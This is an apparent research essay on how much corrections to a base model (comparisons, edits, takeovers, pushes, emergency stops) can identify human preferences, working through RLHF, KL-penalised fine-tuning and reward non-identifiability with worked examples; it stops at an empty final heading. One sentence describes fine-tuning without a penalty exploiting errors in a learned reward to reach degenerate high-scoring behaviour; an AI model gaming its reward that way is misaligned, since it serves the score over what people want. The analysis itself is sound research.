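# Partial identification of human preferences learned as corrections to a base model

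## Base models, corrections and identification

Most systems that learn human preferences start from a model that already does something, such as a language model trained on a large body of text or a working robot controller. People then respond to what it does. They pick the better of two answers, rewrite a paragraph, grab the steering wheel, press a stop button, or push the robot's arm a little to the left. Training uses these responses to change the model. The model before this training is the *base model*, and any human signal that responds to its behaviour is a *correction*. Corrections carry information about what people want, but relative to a base model whose own objective, if it has one, nobody observes. This raises the question of how much even an unlimited supply of corrections could reveal. Econometricians study similar questions under the name *partial identification*.

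The best-known way of training on corrections is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps: train a language model that can follow requests, collect human preferences and fit a model of them, then optimise the language model against that fitted model. In Lambert's example, Llama 3.1 405B Base, trained only to continue text, completes "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with the right name, then continues with unrelated text about internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which went through RLHF and related training, names George W. Bush, gives the dates of his presidency and stops.

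Here "base model" means the model being corrected, though the term often means a raw text predictor like the first of these. In RLHF, the model being corrected has usually already learned to imitate some worked examples. Only its probabilities matter for what follows.

### Rewards, policies and noisy choice

A *policy* gives the probability of each possible output in each situation. For a language model, the situation is a prompt x and the output is an answer y, and π0(y|x) is the probability that the base model gives answer y to prompt x. For a robot, the situation is a state and the output is an action. A *reward function* r(x, y) assigns a number to each output in each situation, with higher numbers for better outputs.

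Someone who maximised a reward function exactly would make the same choice every time. People don't, so the standard models add noise. Under *softmax choice*, the probability of an option is proportional to exp(reward / temperature). With two options worth 1 and 0 and a temperature of 1, the chooser takes the better one about 73 percent of the time. This rises to 98 percent at a temperature of 0.25 and falls toward 50 percent at very high temperatures.

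Economists know the same formula as the multinomial logit. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) traces how economics and machine learning arrived at it in different ways. In the economists' version, the chooser maximises exactly, but the choices look random because they depend on things the observer can't see. In the machine-learning version, the chooser gets an extra reward for keeping its choices varied, so the choices really are random. The two versions can yield the same probabilities, and then an observer can't tell them apart from the choices alone. The difference matters when someone takes the less common option. In the economists' version, that option was the right choice given something unseen, while in the machine-learning version it has a lower reward and the chooser sometimes takes it anyway.

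Most preference data for language models come as comparisons between two answers, and the usual model of them is *Bradley–Terry*, which is softmax choice with two options and the temperature set to 1:

P(y1 preferred to y2 | x) = exp(r(x, y1)) / [exp(r(x, y1)) + exp(r(x, y2))] = σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Developers fit a reward function by searching for the one that makes the recorded comparisons most probable. Fixing the temperature at 1 gives reward a unit: a gap of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in favour of the better answer, and a gap of 3 means odds of about 20 to 1, or 95 percent.

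This model depends only on differences in reward, so adding the same number to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves all predicted comparisons unchanged. It also has a single reward function, although many people supply the comparisons. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, points out that fitting a single score to pooled judgements from people who disagree amounts to choosing a rule for aggregating them. For now, we set that problem aside and use "what people want" to mean a single function.

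### Fine-tuning with a penalty for change

Given a learned reward, the obvious next step is to train the model to earn as much of it as possible. In practice developers also charge the model for moving away from where it began. The charge is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. For a single prompt, the objective is

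J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π0(y)],

where the sums run over answers, the second sum is the KL divergence of π from π0, and the *KL coefficient* β sets the price of moving. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the usual reasons for the penalty: it keeps the model near the answers on which the learned reward is accurate, and it stops the model from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. Rawat puts the first reason more bluntly. Without the penalty, training exploits the errors in the learned reward and ends in degenerate behaviour with high scores.

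The objective has an exact solution, which needs only a little algebra. Collect the terms under one sum:

J(π) = Σ π(y) · [r(y) − β log(π(y) / π0(y))].

Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / [π0(y) exp(r(y)/β)] ).

The expression in square brackets is almost a probability distribution over answers, except that it does not sum to one. Let Z be its sum, Σ π0(y) exp(r(y)/β), and let π1(y) be the expression divided by Z. Then

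J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π, π1).

Z does not depend on π. The best available choice is therefore the one that makes the last term zero, and only π = π1 does so. With the prompt written back in:

**π1(y|x) = π0(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).**

On this account, fine-tuning multiplies each base probability by a factor that grows with the answer's reward and then rescales. Rawat describes a Bayesian reading of the result, in which the base model is the prior over answers, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and π1 is the posterior.

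The example used from here on has one prompt and three possible answers, A, B and C. In pairwise comparisons, people prefer C to A and C to B about 95 percent of the time, and split evenly between A and B. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to these preferences gives learned rewards of (0, 0, 3) for A, B and C. The example uses β = 1.

| Answer | Base probability | Learned reward | Base probability × exp(reward) | Probability after fine-tuning |
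|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.1 | 3 | 2.01 | 0.69 |

The distribution in the last column is a compromise between leaving the base model alone and always answering C. Leaving the base model alone earns an expected reward of 0.30 with no penalty. Always answering C earns 3 but incurs a penalty of 2.30, for a net 0.70. The compromise earns 2.07 and incurs a penalty of 1.00, for a net 1.07, the highest of any distribution. A remains twice as likely as B because the comparisons gave no reason to change that ratio.

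Which answer is most likely depends on β as well as on the comparisons. With the same learned reward, A is the most likely answer at β = 2, with probability about 0.45 to C's 0.33, but at β = 0.5 C has probability 0.98. Developers choose β, so a fine-tuned model's most frequent answer is weak evidence about which answer people like best. The learned reward is better evidence, and anyone who knows β and both sets of probabilities can recover it from the formula. β times the log of the ratio of an answer's probability after fine-tuning to its probability before is 1.93 for C and −1.07 for A, a gap of exactly 3. Rafailov and colleagues built their training method on this inversion.

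The formula describes the optimal distribution, which a real training run only approximates. It also assigns zero probability to any answer that has zero probability under the base model, whatever the answer's reward.

### What unlimited data would show

The developers' estimate of the gap between C and A in the example is subject to *sampling error*, which they can make as small as they like by collecting more data of the same kind. With 100 comparisons of the two, the observed share preferring C could easily be four points above or below the true 95 percent. With 10,000 comparisons, the margin shrinks to less than half a point.

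Some kinds of ignorance remain however much data is collected. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, credits the economist Tjalling Koopmans with first formalising, in 1949, the distinction between such ignorance and sampling error. Koopmans imagined that the researcher already knows the full probability distribution from which the observations come. This removes sampling error, so whatever remains unknown is an *identification* problem. He described the subject as "the limits to which inference even from an infinite number of observations is suspect."

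The developers' comparisons cannot fully identify the reward. Rewards of (0, 0, 3) and (10, 10, 13) predict the same choices, so no number of comparisons will distinguish them. Two such reward functions are *observationally equivalent*. More generally, comparisons determine the reward only up to a shift that may differ from prompt to prompt (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026, *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*). This ambiguity does not harm fine-tuning, because the shift cancels when Z rescales the probabilities, but other ambiguities can.

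The *identified set* of an unknown quantity contains every value consistent with unlimited data and the stated assumptions. If the set has one member, the quantity is *point identified*. If it has more than one but excludes some initially possible values, the quantity is *partially identified*. Manski reports that for most of the twentieth century researchers treated identification as all or nothing, and added assumptions until they got a single number.

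A survey shows how the middle case works. A town asks a large random sample of residents whether they want a new bridge. 80 percent reply, and 60 percent of those who reply say yes. The respondents who want the bridge therefore make up 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 of the sample. The other 20 percent add between 0, if they all oppose the bridge, and 0.20, if they all favour it, so the share of the whole town that wants the bridge lies between 0.48 and 0.68. Asking ten times as many people would not narrow this interval, because a fifth of the larger sample would not reply either. The width of the interval equals the share of people who did not answer. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, work through a US election poll from May 2024 in which 54.4 percent of respondents backed Donald Trump and the response rate was below 1.4 percent. With no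 assumption about the nonrespondents, Trump's support could have been anything from 0.7 to 99.4 percent.

The limits 0.48 and 0.68 are *sharp bounds*, the tightest that the data and assumptions justify. Proving sharpness requires showing, for each limit, a possible world that produces the same data and has its true value at that limit, as the two extreme cases above do. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) proves the result for averages of any bounded outcome. An interval from 0.40 to 0.80 would also contain the true value, but it is wider than necessary. Molinari calls a set that is valid but may be wider than necessary an *outer region*.

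Researchers can easily end up with an outer region by accident if they bound quantities one at a time, because this can lose restrictions that tie the quantities together. Molinari gives a case in which researchers observe two thirds of a population and know nothing about the rest. The observed outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 3. The researchers can compute sharp bounds on the share of people below each threshold, yet some distributions that satisfy all of these bounds are impossible. One of them puts only a ninth of the population between 1 and 2, when the observed people in that range already make up two ninths. Bounding the rewards of A, B and C separately can lose restrictions in the same way.

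Assumptions shrink an identified set. If the silent residents resemble the ones who replied, the answer for the bridge is exactly 60 percent. If their support differs from the respondents' by at most ten points, it lies between 58 and 62. The first assumption buys a single number, but nothing in the survey can test it. Manski calls the trade-off the law of decreasing credibility: the stronger the assumptions, the less believable the conclusion. Not everyone has found the honest interval worth having. The statistician William Cochran, who had helped to propose a worst-case analysis of survey non-response in 1954, later judged the resulting error limits too large to be useful. Manski's answer is that a wide interval reports a real lack of knowledge, and that researchers who dislike it should look for better data or for assumptions they can defend. (How to *act* on a set of possibilities is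 a separate question, and needs a decision rule.)

An identified set can also be empty, which means that no value fits both the data and the assumptions. In that case, at least one assumption is false. A non-empty set does not show that the assumptions are true. According to *Sharp Identification for Regressions with Interval-Observed and Missing Covariates* (2026), it shows only that some admissible distribution is compatible with the model.

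### The part nobody observes

Rawat's survey describes the reward learned in RLHF as partially identified. We next apply the same tools to the base model's side of the problem. This step is our own derivation, not a result from the survey.

Write U for the *intended objective*, the reward function that expresses what the people giving corrections want overall. Write r0 for the *implied base objective*, a reward function for which the base model's behaviour would be optimal under some stated model of choice, such as softmax. The *residual reward* rR is the difference between them, so that

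**U = r0 + rR.**

If the people comparing answers judged each one entirely on its merits, as Bradley–Terry assumes, then the learned reward of (0, 0, 3) is U itself, up to a constant, and C is the answer they want most. But if they were only marking what the base model gets wrong and passing over what it already gets right, then (0, 0, 3) is rR, and U also includes r0. The way researchers describe the KL penalty gives this second reading some support. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026), for instance, describes the base policy as a strong baseline that encodes prior knowledge and safe behaviour, and the penalty as controlling the size of the update that preferences make to it. If the baseline encodes something people value, a reward that describes only the update omits it.

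Fine-tuning gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.21, 0.10 and 0.69 under either reading, but this does not settle which answer people want most. On the second reading, C beats A only if r0(A) − r0(C) is less than 3. With no assumption about r0, any of the three answers could be best, so the identified set for the best answer is {A, B, C}. Assuming softmax choice narrows the set. The base model gives A more often than B and B more often than C, so r0 must rank them in that order. The correction adds nothing to either A or B, so B stays behind A and the set shrinks to {A, C}. Deciding between A and C requires the size of r0(A) − r0(C), but the base model's behaviour shows only that A is six times as likely as C. Converting that ratio into units of reward requires the *base temperature*, which is also unobserved.

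The general problem has the same form. With unlimited data, the developers would know π0 exactly and rR up to a constant for each prompt, but they would never observe r0. The identified set for U is then every sum r0 + rR in which r0 is a reward function that would make π0 optimal under the stated model of choice.

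## What it means for a base model to have an objective

Writing the intended objective as U = r0 + rR assumes that r0 exists. It does if engineers trained a robot controller on a reward they wrote down, even if the people now correcting the robot have never seen that reward. It is less clear whether a language model trained to continue text has an r0, because its probabilities might only summarize its training data.

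### A reward read off the probabilities

Suppose that the base model chooses by softmax with temperature α. For a single choice of answer,

π0(y|x) = exp(r0(x, y)/α) / Σ exp(r0(x, y′)/α),

where the sum runs over all answers y′. Taking logs and multiplying by α gives

**r0(x, y) = α log π0(y|x) + c(x).**

The constant c(x) cancels when we compare two answers to the same prompt. The temperature α does not. In the running example, with base probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, suppose that the learned reward of (0, 0, 3) is only the residual. The answer people want most then depends on α:

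| Base temperature α | r0 relative to A | U = r0 + (0, 0, 3) | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, −0.69, −1.79) | (0, −0.69, 1.21) | C |
| 3 | (0, −2.08, −5.38) | (0, −2.08, −2.38) | A |

The switch comes at α = 3/log 6, or about 1.67. Both rows predict exactly the same base behaviour because the strength of the base model's preferences and the noise in its choices are both three times as large in one row as in the other. More samples from the base model would improve the estimate of π0 but provide no information about α.

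This is harmless in most uses of softmax models, because researchers can set the temperature to 1, as Bradley–Terry does, and that choice fixes the unit of reward. Here, the comparisons have already fixed the unit. Adding r0 to rR requires a conversion factor between that unit and the base model's log-probabilities, and neither the comparisons nor the base model's outputs determine it.

A language model produces an answer one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *Generalist Reward Models* that the one-step formula still holds when each token is a separate step. They treat the model's logits, the raw scores behind its probabilities, as estimates of future reward. The implied reward for each token is α times its log-probability, plus the value of the text before the token, minus the value of the text after it. When these rewards are summed over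 an answer, the intermediate values cancel, leaving α log π0 for the whole answer plus a value that depends only on the prompt. Li and colleagues acknowledge that even full knowledge of a policy is not enough to recover the true reward, so their guarantee covers only comparisons between answers to the same prompt. The guarantee also uses the same α for the true and recovered rewards, so it does not address an unknown temperature.

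Other researchers use stronger wording. *LC-ERD* (2026) describes pre-training as implicitly constructing a reward function in the logits. *Capturing Nuanced Preferences* (2025) takes a model's average log-likelihood per token to reflect its "inherent preferences". However, the average can rank answers differently from the sum. For example, a 5-token answer with a log-probability of −2 per token beats a 15-token answer with −1 per token on the sum (−10 to −15) but loses on the average. Softmax choice among whole answers implies the sum, so anyone who uses the average is assuming a different model of choice and should state it.

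### Two readings of the KL penalty

The formula for the fine-tuned model, π1 ∝ π0 · exp(r/β), has two interpretations, which give all the same probabilities but differ in what π0 represents.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, develop the Bayesian reading, in which π0 is a prior. They count collapse onto a single top-scoring text as a failure even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly, because a language model should still produce varied text. The coefficient β sets how much the evidence from the reward counts relative to the prior. In the running example, the log-odds of C against A start at −1.79 and the comparisons add 3/β, giving 1.21 at β = 1 and −0.29 at β = 2.

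On the prior reading, π0 does not have to be explained by a reward. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never curse but may otherwise behave as before. Its designers can set the probability of every text containing a curse to zero and keep the relative probabilities of all other texts the same, without having to explain those probabilities. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) still uses the prior reading, and proves the same equivalence for agents that take many actions in a row.

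Korbak and colleagues also give the alternative, in which the penalised objective is an ordinary expected reward with the reward redefined as r + β log π0 − β log π, where π is the model in training. They regard this as correct but only a redescription. In support, they point out that maximising reward with no divergence term ruins a language model, and that a method that minimises a different divergence, and is not reinforcement learning, gets comparable results.

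Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Policy Gradient*, take the redescription literally. They build on residual Q-learning, which adapts a policy to an added reward rR without knowing the original reward r0. They treat β log π0 as a reward for doing what the base model would have done, and −β log π as a bonus for varied choices. If the base model is a softmax optimiser with α = β, fine-tuning maximises r0 + rR plus that bonus. They extend this to language models by assuming that human language follows a softmax distribution over some implicit human reward, and that the base model has approximately learned this distribution.

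The two readings differ on whether the base model's probabilities are evidence of what people want. On the prior reading, a high base probability is a reason to keep producing an answer, but not a reason to think it is good. The learned reward contains all the evidence about what people want, so C is the best answer whatever the value of β. On the reward reading, the base probabilities are also evidence of what people want, so a rare answer is best only if its correction is large enough to outweigh its low base probability.

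We cannot settle this from the fine-tuned model, but the condition α = β is a reason to distrust the literal reward reading. Developers choose β, and changing it doesn't change what people want. Yet with the same people making the same comparisons, the summed reward is 1.21 higher for C than for A at β = 1, and 0.58 higher for A than for C at β = 2. So β log π0 can match r0 for at most one value of β, and we cannot tell which from the data.

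Wang and colleagues concede that the base policy's temperature "may not be accessible", and they propose separate weights for log π0 and for the variety bonus. They tried this on simulated robots whose base policies they had trained themselves, so that they knew α. In one task, a four-legged robot that had learned to run forward received an extra reward for moving sideways:

| Policy | Weight on log π0 | Reward on both tasks combined |
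|---|---|---|
| Base policy, unchanged | – | 4,875 |
| Ordinary KL penalty, weight equal to the true α | 0.0001 | 4,019 |
| Separate weights | 0.01 | 5,568 |
| New policy trained on the combined reward | – | 6,185 |

Fine-tuning with the theoretically correct weight scored lower than the robot's unchanged base policy, and a weight a hundred times larger scored higher. The scores varied a lot (standard deviations of roughly 600 to 1,100), and on a hopping robot neither kind of fine-tuning matched the unchanged base policy, so we can't assume the factor of a hundred applies to other systems. Wang and colleagues attribute the result to base policies that are not exact softmax optimisers. A likely contributor is that their policies used the same noise level in every state, so the log-probabilities could not reflect that a wrong move is more harmful in some states than in others. Knowing α is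 therefore not enough if the softmax assumption is wrong.

Developers' use of a KL penalty is also weak evidence of whether they think the base model has good values. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that explicit penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training early at the same KL divergence. The penalized model scores higher on the learned reward, but no higher on the true reward.

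Human ratings provide better evidence that base probabilities track something people like. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) used 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. Each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. Raters tended to rate the answer with the higher log-probability per token as more helpful. The fitted weight on log-probability was 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another, each with an uncertainty of 0.07. This weight describes the raters and is not an estimate of α.

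Zhang and colleagues interpret the weight on log π0 as a bias toward familiar text. That may be right, but the weight could also reflect clarity, since equally correct answers can differ in clarity and clear text may be more predictable. On either interpretation, the learned reward already includes a log π0 term, and the KL penalty adds another. With a weight of 0.57 and β = 1, two equally good answers with odds of 2 to 1 under the base model end up at about 3 to 1 after training. Computing U by adding α log π0 to such a learned reward double-counts log π0 in the same way.

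### Splitting behaviour into a goal and a way of pursuing it

So far the softmax assumption has left only α unknown. The most serious objection to the whole exercise is that behaviour gives no grounds for assuming softmax, or any other link between goals and actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) develops this objection for human behaviour. It describes a person as a reward function R and a *planner* p that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the person's skill, bias and error. An observer who knows the complete policy still sees only the combined result, p(R).

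Every reward function is then possible, because for any R there is a planner that ignores R and outputs the observed policy. Armstrong and Mindermann add a result from Tom Everitt and colleagues about regret, which is the reward an assistant loses compared with the best available policy. Whatever an assistant does without knowing the reward function, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half of the worst possible.

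The usual remedy for too many explanations is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs the pair, and argue that three absurd pairs come close to the minimum in any reasonable programming language:

- a planner that ignores rewards, with a reward of zero for everything;
- a planner that takes the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else;
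- a planner that takes the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward function.

In a talk, Armstrong said that the explanation that rewards whatever a person does implies that every decision of our lives was the best we could have made. Even the correct pair of planner and reward R can be replaced by one that produces the same behaviour, in which the sign of R is reversed and the planner pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives. The new program is about as long, but an assistant that maximises the new reward does the reverse of what the person wants.

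Extending the argument to base models is our own step. Within the softmax family, this means dropping the assumption that α is positive. At α = 0, the base model's behaviour reflects no goal, r0 is flat, and U is the learned reward. At α = −1, the base model favours what it values least, r0 is (0, 0.69, 1.79), and C ranks first by a larger margin than before. Outside the softmax family, r0 can be anything, so corrections that reveal only the difference between U and r0 would leave every possible U in the identified set.

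One reply is that the argument about simplicity is incomplete. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the reasonable pair is more complex than the absurd ones, but they support this only informally. They argue that a reasonable pair would have to specify, for instance, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. But behaviour is complicated too, and the shortest program that reproduces it might do so using the person's real goals and biases. The absurd pairs would then have to contain that program and would be slightly longer. This criticism seems fair, but it doesn't deal with the reversed pair. Reversing twice restores the original, so there is no general reason to expect either pair to be simpler.

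Another reply is that the argument proves too much, since physicists could also split the history of the universe into laws and starting conditions in absurd ways, and this doesn't stop them from doing physics. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* answers that when two physical theories make identical predictions, it doesn't matter which one we use. With preferences it does matter, because people use them to decide what to do, and R and −R recommend opposite actions even though they predict the same behaviour.

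Armstrong and Mindermann's own reply is to add normative assumptions, which are assumptions about goals or planners that observation alone cannot supply. In *Learning human preferences* (2020), Armstrong rejects the view that the result leads to general scepticism, and describes how this remedy could go well or badly. If it goes well, an algorithm can learn enough from a few labelled examples, such as "people are at least weakly rational", to learn the rest from psychology papers and fiction. If it goes badly, preferences and biases are so entangled that each label helps only near the case it describes. In a comment on the post, Sammy Martin suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of, because some biases affect only one of the two. Corrections are evidence of what people approve of, since they record human judgements of the base model's behaviour.

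A fairly weak assumption, that the base model gives better answers at least as often as worse ones, is enough to narrow the best answer to A or C. It fixes the order r0(A) ≥ r0(B) ≥ r0(C) but not the sizes of the gaps. Assuming softmax with an unknown positive α leaves the same two candidates, but also fixes the ratio of the gaps, so that the drop from B to C is 1.58 times the drop from A to B. Researchers who need only the set of possible best answers don't need the softmax assumption.

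### Probabilities that count authors

Even the weak assumption is doubtful for a model trained to imitate text. Training on next-token prediction pushes π0(y|x) toward the share of documents containing x in which y comes next. The figures 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 are then estimates of the proportions of authors who wrote A, B and C.

Li and colleagues prove that logits are a reward function by showing that next-token prediction and a standard method for inferring rewards solve the same maximum-likelihood problem. This equivalence holds for any data, so it does not close this gap. A model trained on the rolls of a loaded die would also have an implied reward, highest for the face that comes up most. The implied reward is someone's goal only if we also assume that the data come from an expert who chooses by softmax.

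A base model trained on many authors' text can't be treated as a model of one expert, because how often the authors write an answer doesn't determine how much they value it on average. Suppose 60% of the authors write A, 30% write B and 10% write C. If each author values their own answer at 1 and the others at 0, the average values of A, B and C are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the authors who write C value it at 10 instead, the averages are 0.6, 0.3 and 1.0, so the rarest answer has the highest average value. The base model is identical in both cases because the authors write the same answers.

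A mixture of authors can also violate softmax choice itself. Softmax implies that the odds between two options stay the same when a third is removed, which is called independence of irrelevant alternatives. According to the *Conclusion* of a Stanford textbook on preference learning, this property fails systematically when people's preferences differ. If a prompt rules out A, softmax predicts that B and C will have probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. But if B is a near-paraphrase of A, the authors who would have written A may all write B instead, making the split 0.90 to 0.10. Developers could test a base model for such shifts, which would be evidence against a single r0 that holds across the two prompts.

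Frequency also reflects things that no author was recommending. Llama 3.1 405B Base drifted into gambling law because web pages wander like that. But probabilities do contain information about quality. Li and colleagues report that rewards extracted from a model's logits outperform asking a model to act as a judge, and can outperform reward models trained on human preferences. Their formula also covers asking a model "Is the answer correct?" and scoring the probability of "Yes". Success with that method shows that the model can recognise good answers, but it may still rarely give them.

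The case for an r0 therefore depends on where the base model came from. It is strongest for a controller trained on an explicit reward, although even then log π0 can be a poor copy of that reward, as with the four-legged robot. A language model trained on worked examples is an intermediate case, since the people who wrote the examples were trying to write good answers. The case is weakest for a raw text predictor. Such models differ measurably in the values their answers favour, but those differences may come from who wrote the training text and how much each of them wrote. A defensible range for α therefore has to include zero for these models, and at α = 0, U is the learned reward alone and C is the best answer.

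## What a correction reveals and what silence reveals

In the running example, people correct the base model by comparing two of its answers. Other kinds of correction also limit what U could be, and doing nothing can too. How much each one reveals depends on what else the person could have done and how much effort that would have taken.

### Corrections as choices

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats every piece of feedback as a roughly rational choice from a set of options. In a comparison the person sees both options, but with a stop button the options of pressing it or leaving it alone are implicit. U assigns value to the robot's behaviour, not to button presses, so each option must also be translated into behaviour. In the paper, pressing the button means the robot stays where it is from then on, and leaving it alone means the robot finishes what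 it was doing. A press is then evidence that staying put is worth at least as much as carrying on.

The table applies this to five kinds of correction, ignoring noise and effort for now. The takeover row adapts a model from *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025), and the push row comes from *Learning from Human Directional Corrections* (Jin, Murphey and colleagues, 2020).

| Correction | Options | Inequality on U |
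|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Either of two outputs | U(chosen) ≥ U(rejected) |
| Edit | The original or the edited version | U(edited) ≥ U(original) |
| Takeover | Acting, or letting the robot act | Value of the person's action ≥ value they expect from the robot's |
| Directional push | A small change in one direction, or no change | U increases in the direction of the push |
| Emergency stop | Halting now, or letting the robot finish | U(halted here) ≥ U(finished) |

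None of these inequalities determines the size of a difference. The gap of 3 between C and A in the running example depends on the Bradley–Terry model. Someone who doubts that model but accepts that people usually pick the better option can still conclude that U(C) ≥ U(A).

The inequalities also depend on correctly identifying the reviewer's options. Suppose a reviewer rewrites A as C. If the reviewer was choosing among A, B and C, then C is at least as good as both A and B. If the reviewer never considered B, the edit is no evidence about B. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess about implicit options can lead to worse conclusions about the reward.

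### Edits that only have to be improvements

*Coactive learning*, which Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012) introduced in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, makes the weaker assumption that the edited version is better than the original, but not necessarily the best possible. For example, someone who clicks on the second and fourth results of a web search would probably have preferred a list with those two at the top, though an even better list may exist.

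Shivaswamy and Joachims checked this assumption on records of 16 undergraduates who used Google to answer ten questions. They moved the results each student clicked to the top of the list, then scored the old and new lists using relevance rankings from five assessors. The new list was better for about 60 percent of queries and worse for about 10 percent. Most of the remaining lists had not changed. When the clicks changed the quality of the list, the inequality failed about one time in seven. The clicks remained reliable even for students who had unknowingly received Google's results in reverse order.

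Edits like these are enough for an algorithm to learn good behaviour if U is a weighted sum of known features, U(x, y) = w · f(x, y), with unknown weights w. The algorithm starts with all its weights at zero and presents the output with the highest score. When the person returns an edited version, the algorithm adds that version's features to its weights and subtracts those of the original.

Two facts limit how much reward the algorithm can miss. Write R for the largest possible length of a feature vector.

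- The original already had the highest score under the current weights, so an update adds at most 4R² to their squared length. After T rounds their length is at most 2R√T.
- The dot product of the learned weights with w equals the total improvement from all the edits so far.

A dot product can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, so the total improvement is at most 2R√T times the length of w. If each edit achieves at least a fraction κ of the improvement available, average regret is at most 2R‖w‖ / (κ√T). Halving this bound takes four times as many rounds. Shivaswamy and Joachims show that no algorithm can beat the 1/√T rate in general.

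An algorithm can have low regret without having identified U. Jin and colleagues point out that regret measures only the value of the outputs, so it can't show that the learned objective approaches the true one. Suppose every output and every edit is equally polite. The learned weight on politeness then stays at zero whatever the true weight is. If a later prompt makes a rude answer possible, the algorithm has no basis for choosing between it and a polite one.

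### Pushes with a direction and a distance

Jeon and colleagues' version of a physical correction uses both the direction and the distance of a person's push on a robot's arm. The options are all the displacements the person could have made, and the robot smoothly bends the rest of its path to fit the new position. The chosen displacement must then be at least as good as every other, which is a strong assumption to make about a push. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021) notes that a robot that treats every aspect of a push as intentional will learn things the person didn't mean to teach it, which the person then has to undo with more pushes.

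Jin and colleagues use only the direction. If u is the robot's planned sequence of inputs and a is the push, they assume that

∇U(u) · a > 0,

so that a small enough change in the direction of the push is an improvement. Half of all possible pushes satisfy this condition, however close the robot already is to the desired motion. If the whole displacement had to be an improvement, the room for a valid push would shrink as the robot got closer, and people would easily overshoot. To allow for noise, Jin and colleagues also let the inequality hold only on average over several pushes.

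Suppose a person pushes an arm 10 cm lower, to keep it near the table, and accidentally also brings it 3 cm closer to themselves. A robot that assumes this displacement was the best possible one infers that the person wanted those 3 cm. The directional inequality is only 10·w_low + 3·w_near > 0, where the weights are the value of each centimetre. It holds even if the person dislikes closeness, as long as the harm of a centimetre nearer is less than about 3.3 times the benefit of a centimetre lower. *Physical Interaction as Communication* instead proposes learning about only one aspect of the task from each push. In simulations with a noisy user, this avoided unintended changes to aspects of the task that were already correct.

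### The cost of correcting

All these inequalities ignore effort. A reader may notice a clumsy sentence and leave it because fixing it isn't worth the trouble. Korkmaz and Bıyık build this into their model of takeovers. In their setting, the person must decide before seeing the robot's next action, and so relies on a prediction of it. The probability of a takeover is

Φ( Q(s, a) − E[Q(s, a′)] − k ),

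where Q(s, a) is the total future reward to expect after taking action a in state s, a is what the person would do, a′ is what they expect the robot to do, and k is the cost of intervening. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the expected gain equals the cost. People are more likely to take over when a robot moves quickly towards a glass jar than towards a plastic one, because more is at stake.

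Without the noise, the model gives a pair of inequalities that apply to edits as well:

- correcting y to y′ implies **U(y′) − U(y) ≥ k**;
- leaving y alone implies **U(y′) − U(y) ≤ k** for every alternative y′ that the person considered.

Suppose developers know only that the cost lies between 0.5 and 2. A reviewer corrects A to C, so U(C) − U(A) is at least 0.5. The same reviewer reads B, thinks of C and leaves B alone, so U(C) − U(B) is at most 2. Subtracting gives

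U(B) − U(A) ≥ 0.5 − 2 = −1.5.

The reviewer never compared A with B, but B can be at most 1.5 worse than A. This limit is sharp if the cost can change between the two decisions, because rewards of (0, −1.5, 0.5) for A, B and C reach it when the cost is 0.5 for the first decision and 2 for the second. If the cost is the same both times, it cancels and U(B) ≥ U(A), even if the cost is unknown. Bounding the two gaps separately gives only the weaker limit of 1.5.

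Costs can also help narrow the range of the base temperature α (this derivation is our own). Suppose the comparisons recorded only the residual, (0, 0, 3), but reviewers edit when the whole answer improves by more than the cost. With a softmax base model, U(C) − U(A) = 3 − 1.79α and U(C) − U(B) = 3 − 1.10α. The edit of A requires α ≤ 1.40, and the silence about B requires α ≥ 0.91. These limits are only as reliable as the assumed range of costs, which must be in the same units as the learned reward.

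Effort also limits what coactive learning can achieve. If people stop editing once the best available improvement is worth less than k, the learner gets no further information, and its average regret can stay close to k no matter how many rounds follow.

When people can correct a system in several ways, their choice among them is also evidence of their preferences. Jeon and colleagues suggest that when someone turns a robot off instead of correcting it, the choice shows that turning it off was more appropriate. If we account for effort, the choice shows only that U(corrected) − U(off) is at most the extra effort of correcting the robot, measured in utility. Pressing a button usually takes much less effort than guiding an arm, so the press may show little more than that the person was busy.

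### Reasons for silence

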